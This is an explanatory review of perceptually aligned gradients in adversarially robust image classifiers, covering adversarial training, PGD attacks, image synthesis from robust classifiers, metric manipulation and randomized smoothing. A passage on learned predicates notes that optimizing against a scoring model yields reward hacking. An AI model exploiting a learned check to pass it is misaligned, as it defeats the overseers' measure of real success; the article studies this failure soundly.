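# Perceptually aligned gradients of robust classifiers as optimization targets

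## What happens when an input is optimized against a classifier

An image classifier is a trained function that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as dog or ship. Because the function is differentiable, anyone with access to it can hold the classifier fixed, choose a class, and adjust the pixels until the score for that class is high. With most classifiers, the resulting picture looks like noise. But if the classifier was trained to resist small input changes designed to fool it, the picture often looks like the chosen class, and researchers call the gradients that produced it perceptually aligned. Engineers have used this effect to generate images. It is also relevant to a more general worry about using any trained model as a test and then optimizing something to pass it.

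*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) compares two networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which makes a classifier resistant to adversarial inputs. For each network, Helland and VanHoudnos searched for the change to the pixels of one bird photograph that would push its classification towards *ship*, allowing a larger change each time. The picture optimized against the ordinary network still looked like a bird with noise on top, while the one optimized against the adversarially trained network gradually became recognizable as a ship. A single photograph is weak evidence, and they call their evidence qualitative, but *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*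 (2019) reports the same contrast for searches that maximize a single internal feature of a network instead of a class.

### Scores, input gradients and adversarial examples

The classifier computes a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each power by their sum over all classes. Either the logit or the probability can serve as the score. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class.

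The input gradient is computed with the same calculus as the gradient used in training, but the weights stay fixed and the score is differentiated with respect to the pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so its input gradient has 3,072 entries, which together give the direction of change in the picture that raises the score fastest. Shown as a picture, the input gradient of a standard classifier looks like static, while that of a robust classifier follows edges and outlines, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

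Ordinary training does little to determine the direction of a classifier's input gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a paper on image generators, cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For logit gradients, this is because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient but leaves the softmax probabilities the same, since the common factor cancels.

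An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong while people still get it right. Such examples are easy to find. Tsipras and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.20% test accuracy. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range, accuracy fell to 0.08%. An adversarially trained classifier kept 57.79% accuracy under the same attack, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower than the standard classifier's, at 86.54%.

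### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim of adversarial training as one optimization problem nested in another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the classifier's weights, *x* a picture, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss and *S* the set of perturbations that the attacker may add. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the weights that make the average loss on the attacked pictures as low as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking each batch of pictures and then updating the weights on the attacked versions with their original labels.

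For the attack they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient with respect to that pixel. If the result falls outside the allowed region, Π brings it back inside. The targeted form replaces *y* with a chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The search that turned the bird into a ship used this form on a trained classifier with fixed weights.

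Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD, with a step size of 2 and a perturbation limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% under ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

The objective guarantees robustness only if the inner search finds the worst perturbation, and nobody can check every point of the region. Mądry and colleagues had good indirect evidence that their search came close. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the losses it reached lay close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Still, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential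 misalignment*, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since a stronger attack may exist that no one has tried.

### Two budgets and two distances

Papers use ε for two quantities that can be set independently. The training budget is the largest perturbation the classifier was trained to resist. The search budget is how far an optimizer may later move an input from its starting point.

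Both need a way to measure the distance between pictures, and two are common. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A full-size input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets every value change by a barely visible amount. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used an L2 budget of 3 to train on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under that budget, an attacker could change nine values from 0 to 1, or change every value by about 2/255.

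Search budgets in these experiments are far larger than training budgets. (Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.)

| Experiment | Distance | Training budget | Search budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 4/255 | 0.125 | 8 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | L-infinity | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
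| Tsipras and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | L2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, ImageNet | L2 | 3 | 40 | 13 |

The training budget can't simply be raised to match, because an attacker with the larger budgets can turn an image into a genuine member of another class, and the original label is then wrong. In the extreme case, described by Mądry and colleagues, each pixel may change by more than half its range. An attacker can then turn any image uniformly grey, which leaves a classifier no way to tell the original classes apart.

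The largest search budgets hardly restrict the search. Two random pixel arrays of CIFAR-10 size lie about 22.6 apart in L2 distance, according to a formula that Salvatore and colleagues give, and the search budget in the table is 30. The adversarial training objective provides no guarantee at such distances, so it does not explain why experiments still produce recognizable pictures there.

### A worked example

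An artificial problem adapted from Tsipras and colleagues shows why optimizing an input against a standard classifier moves it in a different direction than optimizing it against a robust one. The label is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has 900 weak coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 times the label and variance 1.

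A single weak coordinate is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only about 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 keeps the mean at 0.1 times the label but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/30. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, well above the strong coordinate's accuracy.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 can change every coordinate by up to 0.2. Shifting each weak coordinate by 0.2 against the label moves the centre of their average from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label, so a classifier that uses the average is wrong 99.87% of the time. Each shift is a fifth of the coordinate's standard deviation. The strong coordinate has size 1, so it keeps its sign, and a classifier that uses only that coordinate is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

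Training for accuracy alone favours the weak coordinates. A classifier that combined all the evidence optimally would be right about 99.95% of the time, with the weak coordinates contributing 18 to the log-odds on average and the strong one 2.9. Tsipras and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict on data of this kind. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. They also prove that, for a simple linear classifier, standard training relies on the weak coordinates and adversarial training gives them no weight. This second result assumes slightly stronger weak coordinates, with a mean of at least 0.133 when there are 900 of them, so it does not strictly cover the example above. The reason for the zero weights still applies, though, because after the worst shift a weak coordinate points, on average, to the wrong class.

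Suppose someone starts from an input with label −1 and runs a separate search against each classifier to make it output +1. The averaging classifier's input gradient is 1/900 on every weak coordinate and zero on the strong one. The search therefore raises the 900 weak coordinates by amounts that are small compared with their noise and leaves the strong one unchanged, so a person who judges by the strong coordinate sees only some added noise. The robust classifier's gradient is 1 on the strong coordinate and zero everywhere else. The search fails if its budget is below 1, but with a larger budget it changes the strong coordinate enough that the input looks like class +1 to that person.

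The search against the robust classifier made the input look like the other class by flipping the strong coordinate, but it left all 900 weak coordinates leaning toward the old class. Under the problem's statistics, such an input typically still belongs to its old class, with odds of about three million to one, and has an unlucky strong coordinate. Calling the search a success assumes that the strong coordinate defines the class. People do make that assumption for photographs, since they recognize a dog by its visible shape and ignore faint pixel patterns, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

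Robustness always refers to a particular set of changes, and it can make a classifier more fragile to changes outside that set. Shifting 900 coordinates by 0.2 each is a move of L2 length 6, while changing the sign of the strong coordinate takes a move only slightly longer than 1. Against an L2 attacker with a budget of 1, the averaging classifier keeps about 97.7% accuracy. An attacker with a slightly larger budget can make the classifier that reads only the strong coordinate wrong on every input.

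### Learned predicates and three outcomes

The same situation arises outside the laboratory whenever a trained model is used to test whether something has a desired property. A dog classifier becomes such a test, or learned predicate, when someone asks a program to produce a picture that passes it. A predicate's accuracy on test data is then weak evidence of safety, because it measures the error rate on randomly drawn inputs. Optimizing against the predicate is in effect a search for inputs that it wrongly accepts, even if nobody intends to fool it. In the toy problem, the averaging classifier errs on about 13 in 10,000 natural inputs but on nearly all inputs found by a search. When the predicate scores the output of another model in training, researchers call this failure reward hacking.

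A search that ends with a high score can have ended in any of three places.

Optimizing an input against a classifier can produce noise, or something else that no one would recognize. Current standard classifiers still assign such inputs to a class with near certainty. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) started from a black image, set one randomly chosen pixel value at a time to a random number, and kept the change only if the probability of the target class went up. It used no gradients. After 50,000 tries per class, the median probability was 99.61% for a widely used transformer network, with 3.62% of the pixels changed, and 98.02% for an older convolutional network, with 1.25% changed. Robust training does not eliminate this outcome. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on small images, in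 which searches for pictures that two robust classifiers disagreed on often ended in images that people could not recognize.

Optimizing an input against a classifier may produce a recognizable picture of the wrong thing. Reznik and colleagues produced such pictures by searching only among the outputs of an image generator. People largely agreed on what the pictures showed, but robust classifiers often classified them differently. A person who looks at noise can easily reject it, but a clear picture of a frog that a classifier accepts as a bird passes a quick look, as well as any automatic check that only tests whether the picture is clear.

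The optimization may also produce the right object, as in many of the images that Santurkar and colleagues made. The classifier's score is high in all these cases, so telling them apart requires human judgment or some other measure.

### Measures and models used in the experiments

Three automatic measures recur in this literature. The Inception Score runs generated images through a specific trained classifier and is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the average and spread of that network's internal activations on generated images with those on real photographs, so a lower value is better. LPIPS compares two images by the distance between their activations in a trained network, weighted to fit human judgements of similarity, so a low value means the two look alike.

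All three depend on trained networks, so they can share the weaknesses of the classifiers they help to judge. Santurkar and colleagues note that images made by maximizing a classifier's score are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. They argue that the Inception Score will therefore tend to favour such images, because it rewards confident labels.

The CLIP model scores how well an image matches a text. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the text, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists. To classify an image, one compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and takes the best match, so the user isn't limited to a fixed list of classes. CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples too.

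A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and using a trained network to remove it gradually over many steps. At each step, a user can also move the image slightly along a classifier's input gradient to steer it towards a chosen class, and how well this works depends on the quality of the gradient.

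## Image synthesis with a single robust classifier

In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues built an image generator that starts from a rough random picture and changes the pixels until a robust classifier confidently assigns the picture to a chosen class. The generator has no denoising network for the classifier to steer. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on editing images with a classifier, credits Santurkar and colleagues as the first to use a robust classifier for synthesis.

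### Large perturbations that look like other classes

The idea came from an observation that Tsipras and colleagues made in 2018 about adversarial examples for robust classifiers. They ran untargeted PGD on test images to maximize the loss on the correct label, allowing much larger perturbations than those used in training. With standard classifiers, the results looked like the original images plus noise, but with robust classifiers they showed features of another class and could often pass for images of that class.

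They then blended each original picture with its end result in varying proportions, and the pictures in between also looked plausible. Until then, researchers had mostly obtained such smooth transitions from generative models like generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that robust classifiers resemble GANs in this way because GAN training and adversarial training both pit a minimization against a maximization.

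Santurkar and colleagues turned the observation into a method by choosing the target class themselves. Researchers had long maximized the class scores of standard classifiers to see what a network had learned, but they got recognizable images only by adding penalties against unnatural pictures or a separate model of natural images. Santurkar and colleagues used neither of these aids.

### From a seed to a picture

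For each dataset they trained one ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, against seven-step PGD with an L2 limit. The training budgets were 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 3 for ImageNet and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet. They chose the two larger budgets by scaling the CIFAR-10 value roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values. A 224 × 224 picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, which gives 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. They lacked the computing power to search for better budgets, but a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 1 gave almost the same results.

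To generate a picture of class *y*, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the training pictures of that class, drew a seed $x_0$ from it, and searched near the seed for the picture with the lowest loss for *y*:

$$x = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the average picture of the class, and $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance, which measures how each pair of pixel values varies together across the class. For 224 × 224 pictures the covariance would have about 23 billion entries, so they fitted the distribution to pictures shrunk fourfold in each direction, which cuts the number to about 89 million. They then enlarged each seed to full size by repeating pixels.

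PGD then carries out the search. In its usual L2 form, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\|_2}\right)$$

This step follows the gradient's direction exactly and always has length α, unlike the sign-based step. If the image is then more than ε from the seed, Π shortens the total displacement to length ε.

### Starting from an existing picture

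The same search can edit a picture if it starts from that picture instead of a random seed. To turn horses into zebras, Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the two, with a training budget of 5, then started from a horse photograph and maximized the zebra score. This method of image-to-image translation needs no matched pairs of photographs.

For super-resolution, which reconstructs a detailed picture from a small one, they enlarged the small picture by repeating pixels, then maximized the score of its class within a small distance of the enlarged version. Both tasks keep the same objective and change only the starting picture and the search budget.

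Inpainting, the reconstruction of a missing region, does add a penalty. They blanked out a 60 × 60 square at a random position, about 7% of the picture, by filling it with the picture's average colour. They then solved

$$x_I = \underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y) + \lambda\,\|(x - x')\odot(1-m)\|_2$$

where *x* is the damaged picture, and the mask *m* is 1 inside the square and 0 outside. The second term grows with every change outside the square, and λ sets its weight. The search needs the correct label *y*, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged picture. Some of the failures were plausible fillings that differed from the original, and others were plainly wrong.

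With the same kind of penalty, they painted a single feature, such as grass, onto part of a picture by maximizing one activation in the network's last layer before the class scores. They also turned hand-drawn animal sketches into photograph-like images by simply maximizing a class score.

The table gives the settings. Its last column divides the budget by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives the typical change to each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the search spreads its budget evenly. This assumes 224 × 224 pictures everywhere except in CIFAR-10 generation. For inpainting and super-resolution, the paper's appendix swaps the number of steps and the step size, evidently by mistake, and the table corrects this.

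| Task | Search budget | Steps | Step size | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to another class, Restricted ImageNet | 300 | 500 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Generation, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Generation, ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet | 40 | 60 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Translation, two-class classifiers | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Translation, ImageNet classifier | 60 | 80 | 1 | 0.15 |
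| Inpainting, Restricted ImageNet | 21 | 720 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Super-resolution, CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged 7 times | 15 | 50 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Super-resolution, Restricted ImageNet, 8 times | 8 | 40 | 1 | 0.02 |

### What the seed and the distance limit contribute

The classifier isn't the only source of information about the target class. Drawing from the fitted normal distribution is mathematically the same as taking the class average and adding a random blend of the ways in which the individual training pictures differ from it:

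$$x_0 = \mu_y + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,(x_i - \mu_y)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the *n* training pictures of the class and the $z_i$ are independent standard normal random numbers. A seed is therefore a mixture of real photographs of its class. It contains no sharp object, but its colours and coarse layout already come from those photographs.

Pictures of the same class differ only because their seeds differ, since the search is deterministic and the same seed always gives the same picture. A single normal distribution describes a class poorly if its photographs fall into distinct groups, such as close-ups and distant views. Santurkar and colleagues suggest using a mixture of several distributions per class instead.

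The distance limit keeps the result close to the starting picture. In ImageNet generation, the search can change each value by only about a tenth of the range on average, so the result must keep much of the seed's colour and layout. The limit matters most for super-resolution, where the result must match the small picture. In other experiments it has no effect, because the search takes too few steps to exceed it. CIFAR-10 generation takes 60 steps of length 0.5, which cover a distance of at most 30, the same as the limit. Two-class translation takes 80 such steps, which cover at most 40, and its limit is 60. Some later work drops the limit.

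Santurkar and colleagues report no scores for other kinds of seed, so their scores reflect the combined effect of the seed and the classifier. Other experiments in the paper suggest that the classifier contributes much of the result. In one, they started from single photographs and moved each towards several classes in turn, including dog, frog and insect, and the results resembled the target classes. A photograph of something else doesn't show what a frog looks like, so that information probably came from the classifier.

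A more direct test would run the same seeds and the same search on a standard classifier. NeurIPS reviewers asked for this test, and the meta-review of Santurkar and colleagues' paper recommended adding it for completeness. The published score table still lists only robust classifiers for this method. Another reviewer objected to overclaiming, and in their published response Santurkar and colleagues agreed to change the title and to describe the method as a toolkit for image synthesis rather than for computer vision as a whole.

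### The scores

They compared their images with those of BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) presented in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, and WGAN-GP, an older GAN.

| Images | ImageNet Inception Score | ImageNet FID | CIFAR-10 Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 331.9 | | 11.2 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 | 7.5 |
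| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 | 9.22 |
| WGAN-GP | 11.6 | | 8.4 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN on Inception Score but was far behind it on FID, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, it scored below both GANs. The ImageNet comparison mixes image sizes, pairing BigGAN's Inception Score for 256 × 256 images with its FID for 128 × 128 images. Brock and colleagues report an Inception Score of 166.5 and an FID of 7.4 at 128 × 128, and 232.5 and 8.1 at 256 × 256. With both scores taken at 256 × 256, the classifier still leads on Inception Score and is still far behind on FID.

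BigGAN was the state of the art in 2019, but diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the standard way to generate images. Later work with robust classifiers also improved on these scores. The results are now of interest mainly because two automatic measures ranked the same images in opposite orders.

The definition of the Inception Score helps to explain how this could happen:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

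Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the Inception network's probabilities for one image, $p(y)$ is their average over all the images, and KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second. With 1,000 classes, the score lies between 1 and 1,000. If the predicted labels are spread evenly over the classes, the score is 1,000 divided by the effective number of classes over which the network distributes its probability for each image. A score of 259 then corresponds to about 3.9 classes, BigGAN's 233.1 to about 4.3, and the real images' 331.9 to about 3.0. The formula does not compare the generated images with real ones.

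Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score is high because adversarial examples tend to fool other networks, here the Inception network. They expect GANs to do better on FID because their generators learn to make images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones.

Brock and colleagues had described another way a model could get a high Inception Score but a poor FID. The Inception Score doesn't penalize a lack of variety within a class, while FID does. A generator that made only one perfect picture per class would get a nearly perfect Inception Score. When they restricted BigGAN's random input to make its images less varied, the Inception Score kept rising, while FID first improved a little and then became much worse. The robust classifier's images get all their variety from one normal distribution per class, so too little variety is a plausible cause of the poor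 FID.

Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the published numbers how much each contributes. Recomputing the Inception Score with a robust network could help separate them. If the high score came from patterns that fool networks but not people, the score should fall.

The CIFAR-10 images' poor scores fit the adversarial explanation, though the experiment was not designed to test it. Those images are also adversarial examples, but the Inception network learned its classes from ImageNet and describes CIFAR-10 pictures badly. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, list "moving van" and "milk can" among its ten most common labels for CIFAR-10 photographs, although neither is a CIFAR-10 class. They also found that its uncertainty about each picture averaged 1.97 bits for ImageNet photographs, 4.66 bits for CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 bits for random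 pixels. Raising a CIFAR-10 classifier's score for "bird" therefore need not make the Inception network, which has a different list of classes, confident about any label.

### Judging optimized images with a second network

A second classifier provides only a partly independent check on images optimized against the first. The Inception network and the robust ImageNet classifier learned the same 1,000 classes from the same collection of photographs, so an image that scores highly on one because of some quirk of that collection may score highly on the other for the same reason.

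Barratt and Sharma show with a one-dimensional example that the problem would remain even if the scoring classifier were perfect. Suppose two equally common classes follow overlapping normal distributions centred on −1 and +1. The best possible classifier becomes more certain the farther a point lies from zero. The highest-scoring generator therefore outputs points infinitely far out on both sides, where there are no data, and it scores higher than the true distribution. A classifier's confidence measures how much more likely one class is than the other, so it can be high for inputs that look like neither.

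A network used to score images becomes much less reliable once images are optimized against it directly. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) started from random noise and took 100 gradient steps on each picture to raise the Inception network's probability for a random class. At ImageNet size, the pictures still looked like noise but had an Inception Score of 136.8. In a second experiment, they matched each noise picture's activations in the Inception network to those of a real photograph. These noise pictures had an FID of 1.05, far better than BigGAN's 7.4.

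FID was thus no safer than the Inception Score in principle. It was useful as a warning about the robust classifier's images because the search had not optimized for it and the patterns that raised the Inception Score happened not to lower FID.

Both measures can also give good images poor scores. When Alfarra and colleagues changed each pixel value of real ImageNet photographs by at most 0.01, a change too small for people to see, the FID between the changed and unchanged photographs rose to 7,929. They propose computing FID with an adversarially trained Inception network, and found this version harder to manipulate with pixel changes. However, that network still isn't independent of a robust classifier trained on the same photographs.

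Even without any attack, the Inception Score depends heavily on how one computes it. Real ImageNet photographs score about 64 in Barratt and Sharma, 233 in Brock and colleagues, 251 in Alfarra and colleagues and 332 in Santurkar and colleagues. Papers can differ in image size, network version, which photographs they use and how they split them into groups. The robust classifier's 26-point lead over BigGAN is smaller than most of the gaps between these scores.

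Super-resolution results could be compared directly with the original photographs, without a second network. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average squared difference between the pixels of two pictures, and a higher value means a closer match. On Restricted ImageNet, the robust classifier reached 21.53 decibels, and bicubic interpolation, a standard formula for enlarging pictures, reached 21.30. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is statistically significant, but the classifier's squared error was only about 5% lower.

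Much of that result comes from the enlarged picture the search started with. A PSNR of 21.53 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 32 from the original photograph, and the search could move at most 8 from its starting point, so it removed at most about a fifth of the enlarged picture's error. The paper gives no PSNR for the enlarged picture, so the classifier's contribution is unknown. Blurry pictures also tend to get a higher PSNR than sharp ones whose details are slightly out of place, and Santurkar and colleagues saw the clearest gain in sharpness.

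### Accuracy and backgrounds

The robust ImageNet classifier that produced these images was only 45% accurate. The Inception networks that Barratt and Sharma tested were about 76 to 78% accurate on the same 1,000 classes. So a robust classifier can mislabel more than half of ordinary photographs and still be a better optimization target than a standard classifier that mislabels far fewer.

GANs show a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness. Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN's discriminators recognized more than 98% of training photographs as real but only 50 to 55% of real photographs they had not seen, yet these discriminators had guided the generator to its high scores. Unlike the robust classifier, which stays fixed during the search, a discriminator keeps learning as the generator changes.

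A robust classifier can also do well on its own task but work poorly for image synthesis. Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse-and-zebra classifier to resist L-infinity perturbations. When they used it to turn zebra photographs into horses, the results weren't plausible. The classifier appeared to have associated horses with blue sky. L2-robust classifiers trained on the same photographs gave sensible translations.

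Adversarial training doesn't discourage a classifier from using the sky as a feature. An attacker who can change each pixel value only slightly can change a region's average colour only slightly, so a blue sky stays blue. The same is true under the L2 limit. If the sky fills a third of a 224 × 224 picture, about 50,000 values, an attacker with the L2 training budget of 5 can shift the whole region by only about 2% of the range. A large patch of colour is a robust feature under both limits, much like the strong coordinate in the toy problem, but it can still be the wrong feature. The paper doesn't explain why the L2 classifiers avoided it.

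Santurkar and colleagues attribute the problem to the simplicity of the task. A classifier that only has to separate horses from zebras can do so by their backgrounds, and they note that GAN-based translation also sometimes changes the background instead of the animal. They expect richer datasets to solve the problem, because a classifier that distinguishes many classes has to learn more about each one. As a partial illustration, they show translations to zebra and to orange with the classifier trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

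## Whether robustness and recognizable gradients come together

All the recognizable pictures described so far came from adversarially trained classifiers, so the effect might be due to adversarial training and not to robustness in general. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton made a classifier robust by a different method and looked at the pictures it produced. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2023), Ganz, Kawar and Elad tested the converse by training classifiers to have recognizable gradients and then measuring how robust they were.

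### Two meanings of the term

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) credits Kaur and colleagues with coining the term "perceptually aligned gradients". They meant that if you repeatedly change an image along the gradient of a class score, it comes to resemble that class. Other researchers mean that the gradient itself looks meaningful when displayed as an image. For example, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tried to explain why the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks are easier for people to interpret.

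A gradient can look meaningful without being useful for generating an image. The gradient for "cat" at a photograph of a dog might trace the dog's outline neatly but contain nothing that would help to draw a cat. Optimization also takes many steps, with a new gradient at each one, so a single gradient map is weak evidence of where the search will end.

Kaur et al. and Ganz et al. both judge gradients by following them. Ganz et al. define perceptually aligned gradients more loosely, as gradients that agree with human perception, but they test for them by running a large search towards a chosen class and looking for features of that class in the result. They acknowledge that nobody has a quantitative measure of this alignment.

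### Smoothing a classifier with noise

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by running it on many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and taking the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely alters the range of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. Kaur and colleagues averaged the class probabilities instead of counting votes:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

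Here *f* is an ordinary network, called the base network, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise η added to each pixel value. The smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same for any change to the picture with an L2 length of up to

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest averaged probabilities and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, $p_1$ = 0.99 and $p_2$ = 0.01, the guaranteed distance is about 1.16. No attack can beat this guarantee, and adversarial training offers none like it. In practice, one has to estimate the averages from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

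Their base network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added random noise and no adversarial examples. The noise is heavy at σ = 0.5, where a noisy copy typically lies about 194 from the original in L2 distance, but random noise is much easier to withstand than a deliberate change of the same size.

To produce pictures, they searched within an L2 distance of 40 from a starting picture for the one with the highest average logit for the target class *t*:

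$$x^* = \underset{\|x-x_0\|_2 \le 40}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\mathrm{logit}_t(x+\eta)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so at each step they drew 20 noise samples and averaged the gradients of the target logit at the 20 noisy copies. The estimate is right on average because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. This would fail with votes, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes a copy's vote, so the vote's gradient is almost always zero. They ran 300 steps of length 0.7 per picture, or 6,000 gradient computations.

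They also tried maximizing the logarithm of the averaged probability, which is closer to the loss that Santurkar and colleagues used, but the results looked less like the target class. The objective they chose averages logits, so it differs slightly from the smoothed classifier's decision score, which averages probabilities.

### What the pictures can establish

When the search started from a photograph of something else, it added recognizable features of the target class, both against the smoothed classifier and against an adversarially trained network. Against a standard network, the added features didn't form anything coherent. Kaur and colleagues also generated pictures from random seeds, as in the 2019 synthesis method. These resembled their classes but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

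More noise makes a smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate. In a comparison of noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the search tended to produce one whole object at the highest level, while at the lowest it scattered features of the class across the picture.

More robustness did not always produce visibly better pictures. Another comparison used a base network trained with SmoothADV, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier and gives much higher guaranteed accuracy. Picture quality showed no large difference.

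All of this evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged by eye, without human raters or automatic scores. They chose many of the starting pictures and target classes at random, which makes it less likely that they show only the best cases. One clear example is enough to show that the effect can occur without adversarial training, but the pictures are not enough to rank smoothing against adversarial training or to show that every robust classifier has the property. Kaur and colleagues claim only that their results support the hypothesis that every robust classifier has it.

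Averaging might also explain part of the result. SmoothGrad, a method for making gradient maps easier to read, averages gradients over noisy copies in the same way. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Noack, Ahern and colleagues applied it to a standard network and discarded small values, and the resulting maps sometimes picked out features such as a bird's head and neck. Kaur and colleagues did not smooth a network trained on clean photographs, so their main comparison changes both the training and the averaging. They found that one noise sample per step gave only slightly less developed pictures than 20, which suggests that the noise in training matters more. But 300 steps with fresh noise also average over many samples, so the test doesn't settle which matters more.

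### Training gradients to point towards a class

Ganz and colleagues added a term to the ordinary training loss that compares the classifier's input gradients with reference gradients:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\; g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $f_t$ is the logit for class *t*, *C* is the number of classes, and $g(x,t)$ is the direction in which image *x* should change to look more like class *t*. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide, so the second term is smallest when the gradient for every class *t* points along $g(x,t)$. The weight λ sets the strength of this term.

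Nobody knows the true reference directions, so the experiments tested four substitutes. Three of them point from the input picture towards a representative of the target class: an arbitrary training picture from that class, the average of all its training pictures, or its nearest picture to the input in L2 distance.

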